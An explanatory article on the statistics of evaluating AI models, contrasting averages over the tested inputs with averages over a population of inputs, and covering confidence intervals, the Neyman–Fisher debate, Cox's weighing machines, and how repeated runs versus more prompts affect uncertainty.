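# Averaging Evaluation Results over Possible Inputs or over the Inputs Actually Used

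## What are the two averages, and when do they differ?

In an evaluation of an AI model, someone gives the model a set of inputs, grades the outputs and reports an average. The average may be a score, such as the percentage of exam questions the model answers correctly, a failure rate, such as the percentage of requests on which it produces something dangerous, or the effect of a change, such as how much better the model does with a new prompt. Any of these averages can describe only the inputs the evaluator used, or it can estimate the average over a larger collection of inputs the evaluator could have used. Often the same number serves both purposes but has a very different margin of error for each. Under some ways of choosing inputs, the number is right for one purpose and badly wrong for the other.

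*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment on politeness with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers gave the model the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level biology, physics and chemistry. The prompt began "Please answer the following question" in one condition and "I order you to answer the following question" in the other. They asked every question 100 times in each condition because the model's answer to the same question can change from one run to the next.

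An *input*, written x, is whatever the model receives in one trial: here a question, elsewhere a conversation or a software task. (The polite or bossy opening belongs to the condition, so x stays the same across both.) The *score* is the grade for one output, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean score over many runs on the same input estimates the model's *expected score* on that input, s(x). This is a per-input statistic, a number that belongs to a single input. So is the *effect*, the difference between the expected scores in the two conditions:

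t(x) = s_A(x) − s_B(x)

In the politeness experiment, t(x) varied widely from question to question. The two wordings' success rates differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over 100 runs, gaps that large are not due to chance. Across the whole test, however, the differences almost cancelled out. The share of questions the model got right in most of its runs differed by 4 points between the wordings, which could be chance, and the share it got right in all 100 runs did not differ at all. The overall figures are therefore a poor guide to the effect on any particular question.

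### Defining the two averages

Suppose the evaluator runs n inputs, x₁ to xₙ. The *fixed-set average* is the plain mean of the effects on them:

(1/n) × [t(x₁) + t(x₂) + … + t(xₙ)]

The *population average*, written E[t(X)], is the expected effect on an input X drawn at random from a distribution P. The distribution gives every possible input a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the possible inputs can be listed, the population average is the sum of P(x) × t(x) over the list. Both definitions also apply to a single model in a single condition, with s(x) in place of t(x).

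An average over "all possible inputs" is undefined until someone specifies the weighting P. For example, a chemist might ask for a boiling point or a fifty-step synthesis, and a new prompt might help with the second but not the first. Whether the average effect is large or negligible then depends on how much weight each kind of request gets, which testing can't determine. The *target distribution* is the weighting that a claim is about.

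In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out that equal weights for all prompts in a benchmark (a standard published test set) make sense if the prompts are a representative sample of some distribution of interest. They note that this distribution is usually not well defined, because it varies with the use. When they reweighted the prompts of four benchmarks in several ways, scores changed by as much as 10%, and models moved by as many as 5 places in a ranking of 14. The choice of weights can therefore decide the ranking. The results don't show which ranking is right for a given use, because the weights came from statistical patterns in the models' own results and from random draws.

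Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, suggest giving every level of difficulty equal weight as a neutral default when nobody has a reason to prefer another weighting. They fix the average difference between two models along the difficulty scale and let an adversary decide where on the scale it falls. The uniform weighting is then the only one that guarantees the full average difference in the worst case. The argument is sound, but they take the difficulty scale as given. Stretching the hard end of the scale changes the "uniform" weighting, so the default still depends on a choice of scale.

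When P is unstated, readers don't know the *estimand*, which is statisticians' term for the exact quantity that an author intends a reported number to estimate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One works in 65% of attempts and the other in 40%. The first succeeded more often in those attempts, but the claim that it is better in general is about two estimands, and it needs, among other things, a stated distribution over the harmful requests an attacker might make.

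The two averages have several names. In causal inference, they are called the sample average treatment effect and the population average treatment effect. For scores, *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "benchmark accuracy" for the fixed-set average and "generalized accuracy" for the population average. *New Report* announced Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Even the population average is still an average over inputs. The claim that a model "can reason" is about a hidden property of the model, and *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats inferring such a property as a separate and larger step.

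"The inputs actually used" can mean the inputs that the evaluator ran in the test or the inputs that users send after the model is deployed. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) includes both kinds in its examples of evaluation units, which may be benchmark questions or the customer-support conversations that a deployed system handled over some period. From here on, the fixed-set average covers only the inputs that someone ran and graded. User traffic is one possible target distribution, and a test that includes none of it can at best estimate the average over it.

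### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Repeating an evaluation would give a slightly different result. The *standard error* is the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of the results from many repeats. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that captures the estimand in 95% of repeats. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a test with many questions, which is the result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For example, a score of 70% with a standard error of 2 points has an interval from about 66% to 74%.

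The standard error depends on what counts as a repeat. A repeat could mean running the same inputs again and collecting fresh outputs, or drawing fresh inputs from P as well. Statisticians disagree about which an evaluator should use. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers a benchmark on which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Every rerun gives exactly 50%, so the fixed-set average has a standard error of zero. Now suppose there are 100 problems and each repeat brings 100 new ones from a population with the same even split. One batch might have 46 solvable problems and the next 53, so the standard error is 5 points, although the expected score is still 50%.

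An interval can therefore pass a careful check and still cover only one kind of repeat evaluation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which presents a platform for testing models on mathematics, kept the questions fixed, simulated 1,000 re-evaluations with four answers per question, and counted how often the interval contained the true expected performance. The method it adopted succeeded 95.99% of the time, against a nominal 95%. This is good evidence about the uncertainty on those questions, but not about how the model would do on next year's questions.

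### Three cases

Whether the averages agree depends on how much the effect varies across inputs and on the *selection rule*, which is how the tested inputs were chosen. Random selection draws each input with the probability that P assigns to it. Deliberate selection picks inputs for a property such as topic, difficulty or date. Adversarial selection searches for inputs on which the model fails, often using the model's earlier answers to decide what to try next.

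The numbers below are invented. An evaluator compares a new prompt with an old one on 100 questions. In the target distribution, 80% of questions are short and 20% are long. Effects are in percentage points. The evaluator has run each question enough times to know every t(x) exactly, so the only uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. The last column applies Miller's recipe to the 100 effects, as if the questions were drawn at random from P.

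| Case | Effect on short questions | Effect on long questions | Long questions in the test | Fixed-set average | Population average | 95% interval from the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect on every input | +4 | +4 | any number | +4 | +4 | 4 to 4 |
| Effects vary, random selection | 0 | +20 | 23 | +4.6 | +4 | 2.9 to 6.3 |
| Effects vary, deliberate selection | 0 | +20 | 60 | +12 | +4 | 10.1 to 13.9 |

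When the effect is the same on every input, the two averages are equal, however the inputs are selected. Even ten questions chosen to make the new prompt look bad would show the same +4. Real effects are seldom this uniform. On right-or-wrong questions, this is because a model cannot improve on a problem it already solves every time. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and found that, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. On a test like that, a change that helps at all will help on some problems but cannot help on others.

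With varying effects and random selection, the evaluator's single result, +4.6, is the natural estimate of both averages. It is exact for the fixed set but 0.6 too high for the population, because the draw happened to contain 23 long questions where 20 would have matched P. The evaluator cannot see that error, but the interval for the population average allows for it and here contains the true value of +4. How much wider this interval is than the one for the fixed set depends on the spread of the effects. For the single-model scores of Zhou and colleagues, the interval for new problems was roughly four times as wide as the interval for the same 99 problems. The wider interval can change the conclusion of a comparison. In NIST's analysis of GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar ones.

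When effects vary across questions and the questions are chosen deliberately, the two averages themselves differ. The +12 is a correct fixed-set average, but it is three times the population average, and its interval, 10.1 to 13.9, excludes the true population value. Adding more questions chosen in the same way would make the problem worse in one respect, because the interval would narrow around 12. The estimate can also have the wrong sign. If the new prompt lowered scores on short questions by 6 points, the fixed-set average would be a gain of 9.6 points, while the population average would be a loss of 0.8.

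The size of the gap follows from a short calculation. Let q be the share of the test that a kind of input takes up, P its share of the target distribution, and t the effect on it (the same, as here, for all inputs of that kind). Then, summing over the kinds of input,

fixed-set average − population average = Σ (q − P) × t

In the example, the gap is (0.4 − 0.8) × 0 + (0.6 − 0.2) × 20 = 8. The differences q − P always add up to zero, so the gap is zero when t is constant, as in the table's first row. In statistical terms, the gap is the covariance between t and q/P, the factor by which the test over-represents a kind of input. A lopsided test therefore does no harm if its lopsidedness is unrelated to the effect. Choosing questions in alphabetical order would probably be safe, but choosing the hardest ones probably would not, because difficulty and effect tend to go together.

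Few selection rules used in practice are as harmless as alphabetical order. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems on LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and they concede that these are all the problems from one time window, not a random sample of a wider set. *A Judge Should Know What Changed (2026)*, on models that grade other models' outputs, kept only the test items that passed a screening step, so its results hold for those items, which differ from the ones a grading model would grade in use. Averaging over a fixed set also requires deciding which unit to weight equally. The same paper edited each item and checked whether the grade changed. Some sentences allowed more edits than others, so it gave each original item, rather than each edit, equal weight to keep those sentences from dominating the average.

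Sun and colleagues bound the gap between the two averages when the effect depends only on difficulty. They measure how far, on average, a benchmark's items would have to move along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 to match the target distribution. The gap is at most that distance times the maximum rate at which the effect changes with difficulty. Of the 25 benchmarks they examined, 10 were at a distance of 0.10 or more from the uniform weighting. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was at 0.164. If the difference between two models' scores changes by at most 30 points per unit of difficulty, their difference on MATH-500 is within about 5 points of their difference under the uniform weighting. Adjacent models on a leaderboard often differ by less than that. The bound is also no longer guaranteed if equally difficult questions respond differently to the change being tested.

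## Why do statisticians disagree about which average to estimate?

Statisticians were arguing about the two averages long before anyone evaluated a language model. Their examples are plots of land, patients and school pupils, and they call whatever receives a treatment a *unit*. Each unit i has two *potential outcomes*: Y_i(1), the result if it gets the treatment, and Y_i(0), the result if it does not. The difference is the effect on that unit. The *sample average treatment effect* (SATE) is the mean of these effects over the n units in the experiment, and the *population average treatment effect* (PATE) is the expected effect on a unit drawn at random from some larger population. If the units are inputs and the treatment is a new prompt or a new model, the SATE is the fixed-set average and the PATE is the population average. An evaluator can run both models on every question, whereas a patient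 in a trial usually gets either the drug or the placebo, so half of the potential outcomes stay unknown.

### Neyman's field and Fisher's hypothetical population

The fixed-set tradition goes back to an essay on crop trials that Jerzy Neyman published in Polish in 1923, translated into English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman imagined a field of m plots and, for each crop variety, an urn with m balls, each labeled with a different plot and the yield that the variety would give there. Sowing a variety on a plot meant drawing that plot's ball from the variety's urn. The plot's balls were then removed from all the other urns, because a plot can grow only one variety at a time. The yields are fixed, and only the draw is random. The aim is to compare the varieties' average yields over the plots of this one field.

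Agricultural writers of the time treated the yields of different plots as independent measurements of a single true yield, with errors that followed the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. Neyman's urn model did not need these assumptions. He objected that yields often did not follow that curve, and that high and low yields tended to cluster across a field.

R. A. Fisher, chief statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, started from a population instead. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), he wrote that the purpose of statistics is to reduce data, replacing a mass of figures with a few that carry the relevant information. To do this, the statistician constructs a hypothetical infinite population, treats the data as a random sample from it, and estimates the few numbers that describe the population. On this view, a one-in-six chance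 of throwing a five is the frequency of fives in an infinite number of imagined throws, not a forecast about the next six throws or the next six million.

Fisher anticipated the objection that nobody had drawn a sample from any such population. He answered that any set of independent measurements is a random sample of the numbers that the same causal conditions would produce. Fisher wrote that the practical statistician must therefore keep asking, "Of what population is this a random sample?" This answer is hard to refute, but it covers only those conditions. If three professors write an exam, their questions are, in this sense, a sample of the questions they would have gone on writing in the same circumstances, but nothing follows about the questions anyone else would ask. A few years later, in *Theory of statistical estimation*, Fisher (1925) conceded that the idea of an infinite hypothetical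 population needed a more precise logical definition.

Neyman and Fisher fell out publicly in 1935, when Neyman presented a paper to the Royal Statistical Society. *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (Sabbaghi and Rubin, 2014) shows that they were arguing about a related question. Fisher tested the hypothesis that the treatment had no effect on any plot, while Neyman tested the hypothesis that its effects averaged out to zero over the field. Under Neyman's hypothesis, a fertilizer that helped half the plots and harmed the rest equally would count as making no difference. Fisher's response was scathing, and the two never reconciled. Fisher was the only discussant to point to a faulty equation in Neyman's appendix, and Sabbaghi and Rubin confirm the mistake.

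Neyman argued in his defence that small differences in how two varieties react to the soil don't matter to agriculture, and that what matters is whether the varieties give different yields "on a larger field". That phrase may mean the whole experimental field or the farms beyond it, but a farmer choosing seed for next year needs the second reading. Fisher is also hard to place in one camp, since his test of "no effect on any plot" relies only on the random assignment and needs no population. Kline and Masten (2025) point out in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* that the current names for the two approaches, *design-based* and *superpopulation*, come from survey sampling.

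### The case for each target

Kline and Masten give an example with six units and outcomes between 0 and 1. The table shows all twelve potential outcomes, although an experimenter would see only one per unit.

| Unit | Outcome if untreated | Outcome if treated | Effect | Group in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | untreated |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | untreated |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | untreated |
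| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | treated |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | treated |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | treated |

The SATE is 0.55. The experimenter sees an average of 0.77 in the treated group and 0.10 in the untreated group, and so estimates 0.67. The estimate is too high because units 4 to 6 happen to do better than the others with or without the treatment. Such an imbalance is quite likely when only six units are randomly assigned. But across all 20 ways to choose three of the six units for treatment, the estimate averages exactly 0.55, with a standard error of 0.079. This calculation relies only on the random assignment, which the experimenter carried out and can document, and not on where the six units came from.

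A superpopulation analysis adds the assumption that the units are a random draw. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes this assumption as typically unverifiable, and it is especially doubtful in online experiments, where users arrive over time and early arrivals may differ from later ones. A superpopulation analysis also gives a weaker guarantee. According to *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026), its interval can have the right coverage on average over many possible sets of units but fail for particular sets, whereas a design-based interval must work for each set. *Inference on a New Class of Sample Average Treatment Effects* (Sekhon and Shem-Tov, 2017) quotes with approval the economist Guido Imbens's remark that, without further assumptions, the sample carries no information about the PATE beyond what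 it carries about the SATE.

On the other side, hardly anyone runs an experiment just to learn about the units in it. When a drug trial ends, its patients have already been treated, and the decision is about future patients. *Randomization Restrictions* (2025) observes that people who enrol in a trial typically differ from the wider group of interest. This is a good reason to doubt the random-draw assumption, but estimating the SATE instead does not remove the difference. The doctor still has to generalize to future patients, and the interval no longer allows for the uncertainty in that step.

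How much the choice of target matters depends on how the units were selected. For experiments that cover one region or a selected group of participants, *Randomized Experiments with Ambiguous Record Linkage* (2026) sensibly targets the sample average treatment effect (SATE) by default, and allows a wider target if the sample is a random draw from a well-defined subpopulation. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) accepts either target and says only that researchers should choose one deliberately.

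The statistician Oscar Kempthorne doubted in 1952 that an average was the right thing to estimate. In a passage that Sabbaghi and Rubin reproduce, he accepted that Neyman's question suits a technological experiment on a particular batch of material that will later go into production. In more fundamental research, he thought, the interesting discovery is that treatments have different effects on different plots, and researchers should next explain why.

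### One estimate, two standard errors

The choice of target usually leaves the estimate unchanged. In a simple randomized experiment, people in both traditions subtract the untreated average from the treated one. The standard errors differ in theory, and Ding, Li and Miratrix (2017), in *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference*, set out how. For the SATE, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

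S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − S_τ²/n

Here S₁² and S₀² are the variances of the treated and untreated outcomes over all n units, S_τ² is the variance of the effects, and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups. For the PATE, the last term drops out because uncertainty about which units were drawn adds back the variance that this term subtracts. In the six-unit example, the standard error rises from 0.079 to 0.116 if the units are a random draw from a large population with the same variances.

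An experimenter who sees only one outcome per unit cannot calculate S_τ². Neyman therefore advised assuming that both varieties respond to the soil in the same way. Because this sets the term to zero, both traditions report the same standard error. Neyman warned that the standard formula usually overstates the error, and he suspected that researchers had often dismissed real differences as chance. Ding and colleagues prove that the resulting interval is valid for the SATE, though possibly too wide, whether or not a larger population exists. They first show that Neyman's variance formula holds on average over samples from any population, and then that it can do so only if it holds for every set of units.

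A standard error for the effect in the population can safely be used for the effect in the sample, but the reverse is not safe. In *Inference with weights*, Hartman, Hazlett and Sadeghpour (2026) study estimates that adjust for differences in background characteristics between the treated and untreated groups. The standard error they recommend for the effect in the sample is too small for the effect in the population, so they add a correction that is larger when the effect depends more strongly on those characteristics.

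The borrowing is also no longer justified when both outcomes are visible, as when an evaluator runs two models on the same questions. If an experimenter could observe every number in the six-unit table, they would know that the SATE was exactly 0.55, but the standard error for the PATE would still be 0.085. An evaluator therefore cannot print the same interval for both targets and leave the target unstated, as a crop scientist could.

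Even for a fixed set of people, there is more than one average effect to estimate. Sekhon and Shem-Tov reanalyse data on 50 Turkish shoe workers exposed to benzene and 20 local residents who were not, and for illustration they treat exposure as if it were random. They use the same difference in means to estimate the average effect on all 70 people, on the exposed workers, and on the residents had they been exposed. Compared with the interval for all 70 people, the interval is 27% shorter for the workers and 55% longer for the residents.

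### A design can help in one setting and hurt in another

The target can also change which experiment is better. *Blocking* means sorting units into similar groups and randomizing within each group. Some statisticians had concluded that blocking never reduces precision, and others that it can. Pashley and Miratrix (2021), in *Block what you can, except when you shouldn't*, show that both conclusions were right because they rested on different assumptions about where the units came from.

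Suppose two classes have two pupils each. In each class, one pupil will pass a test and the other will fail it, whatever the teaching method, so the true effect is zero. If the experimenter picks any two of the four pupils at random for the new method, the estimated effect has a variance of 1/3. Blocking, which means picking one pupil at random from each class, raises the variance to 1/2 for these four pupils, because each within-class comparison is then between a pass and a fail. Now suppose the pupils are instead drawn at random from two large year groups, and half the pupils in each group would pass. Some draws put two passes in one class and two fails in the other, and blocking then helps. Over all draws the gains and losses cancel, and both designs have a variance of 1/4.

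Pashley and Miratrix find that when every block has the same proportion of treated units, blocking can hurt if the target is the fixed set. If the target is a population, blocking cannot hurt when the experimenter draws a set number of units at random from each of several large, predefined groups, but it can when whole blocks are sampled, as with pairs of twins. If the treated proportion varies from block to block, blocking can hurt in all five settings they examine. They expect the harm to be small in practice and recommend blocking on anything likely to predict the outcome.

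### Cox's two instruments

Another argument for the fixed set is that statisticians should disregard the randomness of a draw once they know its result. This applies even if the population is not in doubt and the draw was truly random.

The standard example comes from *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958). A fair random device selects one of two normal distributions. Both have the same unknown mean θ, but the first has a much larger variance. The experimenter gets one observation and knows which distribution it came from. Statisticians usually retell this with a crude and a precise weighing machine.

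Suppose the experimenter wants to test whether θ is zero or positive, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The obvious rule is to conclude that θ is positive when the reading exceeds 1.64 standard deviations of the machine actually used. Over many repetitions that include the random choice of machine, a different rule detects more real effects of the size Cox considers. It sets the threshold at about 1.28 standard deviations for the crude machine and 5 for the precise one. The precise machine then almost never gives a false alarm, so the crude one can give false alarms nearly 10% of the time while the average stays at 5%.

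Cox considered this second rule useless for someone who wants to learn from the data at hand. A person with a reading from the crude machine faces a false-alarm rate of 10%, and it doesn't matter that the device might have selected the other machine. *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example* (2017) gives a simpler version, in which one scale is always right and the other is right half the time. The chance of a correct weight is three in four before the scale is chosen, but one in two for someone who knows they stood on the second scale.

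Statisticians call this reasoning *conditioning*. Some features of the data carry no information about the unknown quantity, and conditioning means judging precision only against hypothetical repeats that share those features. The choice of machine is such a feature, because its probabilities are the same whatever θ is. Cox gives the inputs of a regression as another example. If an outcome depends on an input through a straight line plus normally distributed noise, and the distribution of the inputs is known, then the observed inputs carry no information about the line, so the analyst should hold them fixed.

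This reasoning seems to extend naturally to evaluations. The random choice of 100 questions from a question bank has nothing to do with how good the model is. By analogy, the evaluator should take those questions as given and report only the uncertainty from rerunning them.

But both of Cox's machines measure the same θ, so changing the machine changes only the precision of the reading, whereas changing the questions changes the average that the reruns estimate. In Ye's example of a model that always or never solves each problem, an interval of zero width is correct for the batch that the evaluator ran but, for most batches, wrong for the population. Conditioning settles how to state an estimate's precision once someone has chosen the quantity to estimate, but not which quantity they should choose.

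An evaluator who applied the principle strictly to the population average would have nothing to report, because the results on 100 known questions are compatible with any results on the questions left in the bank. The random draw connects the two sets of questions, so an analysis that disregards the draw needs a model of how scores vary across questions to connect them instead.

Cox's idea can still be used in a more modest way. In the earlier example with short and long questions, the random draw contained slightly too many long ones. An evaluator who knows the share of long questions in the target distribution can reweight the results to match it, which brings the estimate down to the true 4 points. This accounts for the draw that actually occurred while still estimating the population average.

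### When the model is only approximately right

The analogy with the two machines would hold if every set of inputs had the same target. That happens when the effect is the same on every input, or when a regression line fits exactly. Cox's regression example assumes an exact fit. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, work out what happens when the fit is not exact.

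Suppose an outcome is the square of the input, with no noise, and an analyst fits a straight line. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Buja and colleagues show that the best-fitting coefficients depend on the distribution of inputs if and only if the true relationship is not linear. Two studies that fit the same model to the same variables can therefore report different slopes even if neither contains a mistake. The slope is then partly defined by the distribution of inputs, so the reason for ignoring that distribution no longer holds.

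The uncertainty changes too. If the analyst draws fresh inputs and fits the line again, the slope will come out slightly different, even though the outcomes contain no noise. Buja and colleagues split the total variance of a fitted coefficient into two parts:

total variance = average variance with the inputs held fixed + variance of the best fit from one set of inputs to the next

An analyst who holds the inputs fixed counts only the first part. In the noiseless example that part is zero, so the analyst would report no uncertainty about the slope, even though it changes with every new draw.

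The standard errors that regression software prints by default can be too small or too large, because they also assume that every departure from the line is noise of constant size. Buja and colleagues compared them with standard errors that don't depend on the model being right, using data on homelessness from 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. For the percentage of industrial property, the more robust standard error was 1.84 times as large, which made an apparently clear association doubtful. For median income, it was 0.58 times as large.

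A plain average is the simplest regression, a horizontal line fitted to the scores. That line is the correct model only if the expected score is the same on every input, which is almost never true. The first part of the variance is then the noise between reruns, and the second is how much the fixed-set average varies from one random set of inputs to the next. The argument about regression slopes therefore also applies to average scores and average effects.

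Defenders of fixed inputs reply that an analyst should check the model and improve it if it fits badly. Buja and colleagues agree that checks should be mandatory but doubt they are enough. Choosing a model by looking at the data invalidates the usual standard errors, and with many variables, a wrong model can still produce residuals that look right. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), states the resulting principle: "When regressors are random, they should be treated as random."

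The theory behind the principle assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution. An evaluator who picked the inputs by hand has no such distribution. They can still treat the inputs as random, but only by imagining a population the inputs were drawn from, and then they have to answer Fisher's question about which population that is.

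## How much more uncertain is a result that must cover new inputs?

Suppose the evaluator can answer Fisher's question because the tested inputs are a random draw from a stated population. The evaluator can then use the same estimate for both averages, but still has to work out how much wider the interval for the population average should be.

### Two sources of error

An evaluator draws n inputs at random and runs a model K times on each. Let μ be the population average of the expected score s(x). The overall mean score differs from μ by

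(mean score − fixed-set average) + (fixed-set average − μ)

The first error comes from randomness in the answers between reruns, and the second comes from which inputs were drawn. The first error averages to zero over reruns for any set of inputs, so the two errors are uncorrelated and their variances add.

Let W (for "within") be the variance of a single run's score on a given input, averaged over inputs. Let B (for "between") be the variance of s(x) from one input to another. Then

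variance for the fixed-set average = W/(nK)

variance for the population average = W/(nK) + B/n

This is an instance of the law of total variance. The number of runs, K, appears only in the W term. Repeated runs can therefore shrink the fixed-set error to zero, but the population variance never falls below B/n, which only more inputs can reduce.

On right-or-wrong questions, B and W always add up to μ(1 − μ). The model in Ye's example always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so B is 0.25 and W is zero. These values are reversed for a model with an even chance on every question. With one run per question, the evaluator cannot tell these models apart, and the only interval they can give for the fixed set is probably too wide. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate B and W.

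The same formulas hold for an effect, with t(x) in place of s(x). B is then the variance of the effect across inputs, and W is the sum of the run-to-run variances in the two conditions.

### Sixteen prompts, fifty runs

In this invented example, an evaluator compares two models on 16 prompts and runs each model 50 times on each prompt. The new model's true success rate is 30 percentage points higher than the old one's on eight prompts and 10 points lower on the other eight, so the average effect is +10 points. All the success rates are near one half.

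At a success rate near one half, a single run has a variance of about 0.25, or 2,500 in squared percentage points. The difference between one run of each model has twice that variance, so W is 5,000. Averaging over 50 runs reduces the variance to 100, so the measured effect on any one prompt is typically off by 10 points. Averaging over 16 prompts reduces it further to 100/16 = 6.25. The standard error is the square root of this, 2.5 points, and the fixed-set interval is 10 ± 4.9.

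For new prompts, the evaluator must add the variance of the true effects, B. Every true effect is 20 points from the mean of 10, so B is 20² = 400. The total variance is (400 + 100)/16 = 31.25, the standard error is 5.6 points, and the population interval is 10 ± 11.0.

The first interval runs from about 5 to 15 and the second from about −1 to 21. The data thus show that the new model does better on these 16 prompts, but not whether it would do better on average on new ones.

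In practice, the evaluator does not know the true effects but can calculate the population interval from the 16 measured effects. Their standard deviation already reflects both sources of variance, and dividing it by √16 gives the standard error. With so few prompts, a careful evaluator would also replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.13, from the t-distribution, which widens the interval to about ±12.

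The second interval is so wide because the mix of prompts in a sample of 16 can differ substantially from the mix in the population. Suppose the population contains only these two kinds of prompt, and a quarter of them gain 30 points while the rest lose 10. The population average is then zero, but a random draw of 16 prompts would include eight or more that gain 2.7% of the time. That is just above the 2.5% chance of error usually allowed in each direction, so the evaluator cannot rule this population out, even after enough runs to know the effect on each sampled prompt exactly.

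The next table gives the margins (the ± part of the interval) for other designs. The last two rows use the same 800 runs per model as the first.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt for each model | Margin for the same prompts | Margin for new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| 16 | 500 | 1.5 | 9.9 |
| 16 | unlimited | 0 | 9.8 |
| 80 | 10 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| 800 | 1 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

(The 9.8 in the third row comes from a normal approximation and would just exclude zero, unlike the exact count above.)

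Running the same prompts ten times as often narrows the margin for new prompts by only about a tenth. Spreading the original number of runs over 800 prompts cuts that margin by more than half and leaves the fixed-set margin unchanged, because the fixed-set margin here depends only on the total number of runs.

New prompts can be expensive to write and check, however. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per input that gives the most precise population estimate for a given budget:

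K = √(c × W/B)

Here c is the cost of a new input divided by the cost of a run. In the example, if a new prompt costs as much as 100 runs of the pair of models, the best choice is about 35 runs on each prompt. For the single-model scores in their own study, where W was much smaller than B, repetition was worthwhile only when a new problem cost more than about 3.5 runs.

### Miller's case for the wider interval

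Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, made the first prominent statement of this approach for language models in 2024. He asks evaluators to suppose that a benchmark's questions come at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" superpopulation, so that they can study the underlying skill and not just the questions in the test. He derives his formulas from this assumption but does not argue that any particular benchmark satisfies it.

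The evaluator first averages the runs on each question and then calculates the standard error from the n question averages. Pooling all nK runs as if each were a separate question is a mistake because it divides B by nK, while the population calculation needs B/n and the fixed-set calculation needs no B. On the programming problems Zhou and colleagues studied, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the same problems.

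Miller also calculates how much repetition can help when expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes B 1/12 and W 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Repetition can help much less on real problems. For the median model that Zhou and colleagues tested, unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14%, compared with 42% in Miller's example. The 14% depends on their settings, particularly a fairly low *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are.

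Lowering the temperature further can remove the randomness in the answers without making the result less uncertain. Miller shows this using a true-or-false test with the same even spread of expected scores. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so W falls from 1/6 to zero. But B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, because the model now gets each question either always right or always wrong. The result from a single run per question is as uncertain as before, and the evaluator can no longer reduce the error by averaging more runs. The change can also shift the expected score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade in comparisons of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The randomness of the answers caused more of the error at a temperature of 0.8, and the differences between questions caused more at 0.2, but the total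 stayed about the same.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from *paired differences*, which are one model's score minus the other's on each question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and subtraction removes this shared difficulty. In Miller's example, where the two models' expected scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no run-to-run noise, pairing cuts the variance by a third.

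Pairing helps only with the B part. The two models' answers to a given question vary independently, so subtracting one score from the other does not cancel that noise. The fixed-set error consists only of that noise, so it is the same with or without pairing.

Repeated runs therefore help comparisons more than they help single scores. Once pairing has removed the shared difficulty, much of the remaining error is run-to-run noise. Wang measured the error from differences between questions and the error from run-to-run noise for many model pairs, and found that the noise was usually larger. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the standard error from differences between questions was typically less than half that from run-to-run noise. It was about a sixth in one comparison, on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, of two training runs that started from the same model. Averaging 36 runs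 per task in that comparison would reduce the total error to roughly a quarter of its single-run value.

Wang reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between typical models that solve about half the problems had to reach 11 points to be statistically significant when the analysis ignored the pairing. The threshold fell to 8 points with pairing, and to 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging over many runs. All of these results come from tests that grade answers as correct or incorrect, and Wang notes that other kinds of evaluation may behave differently.

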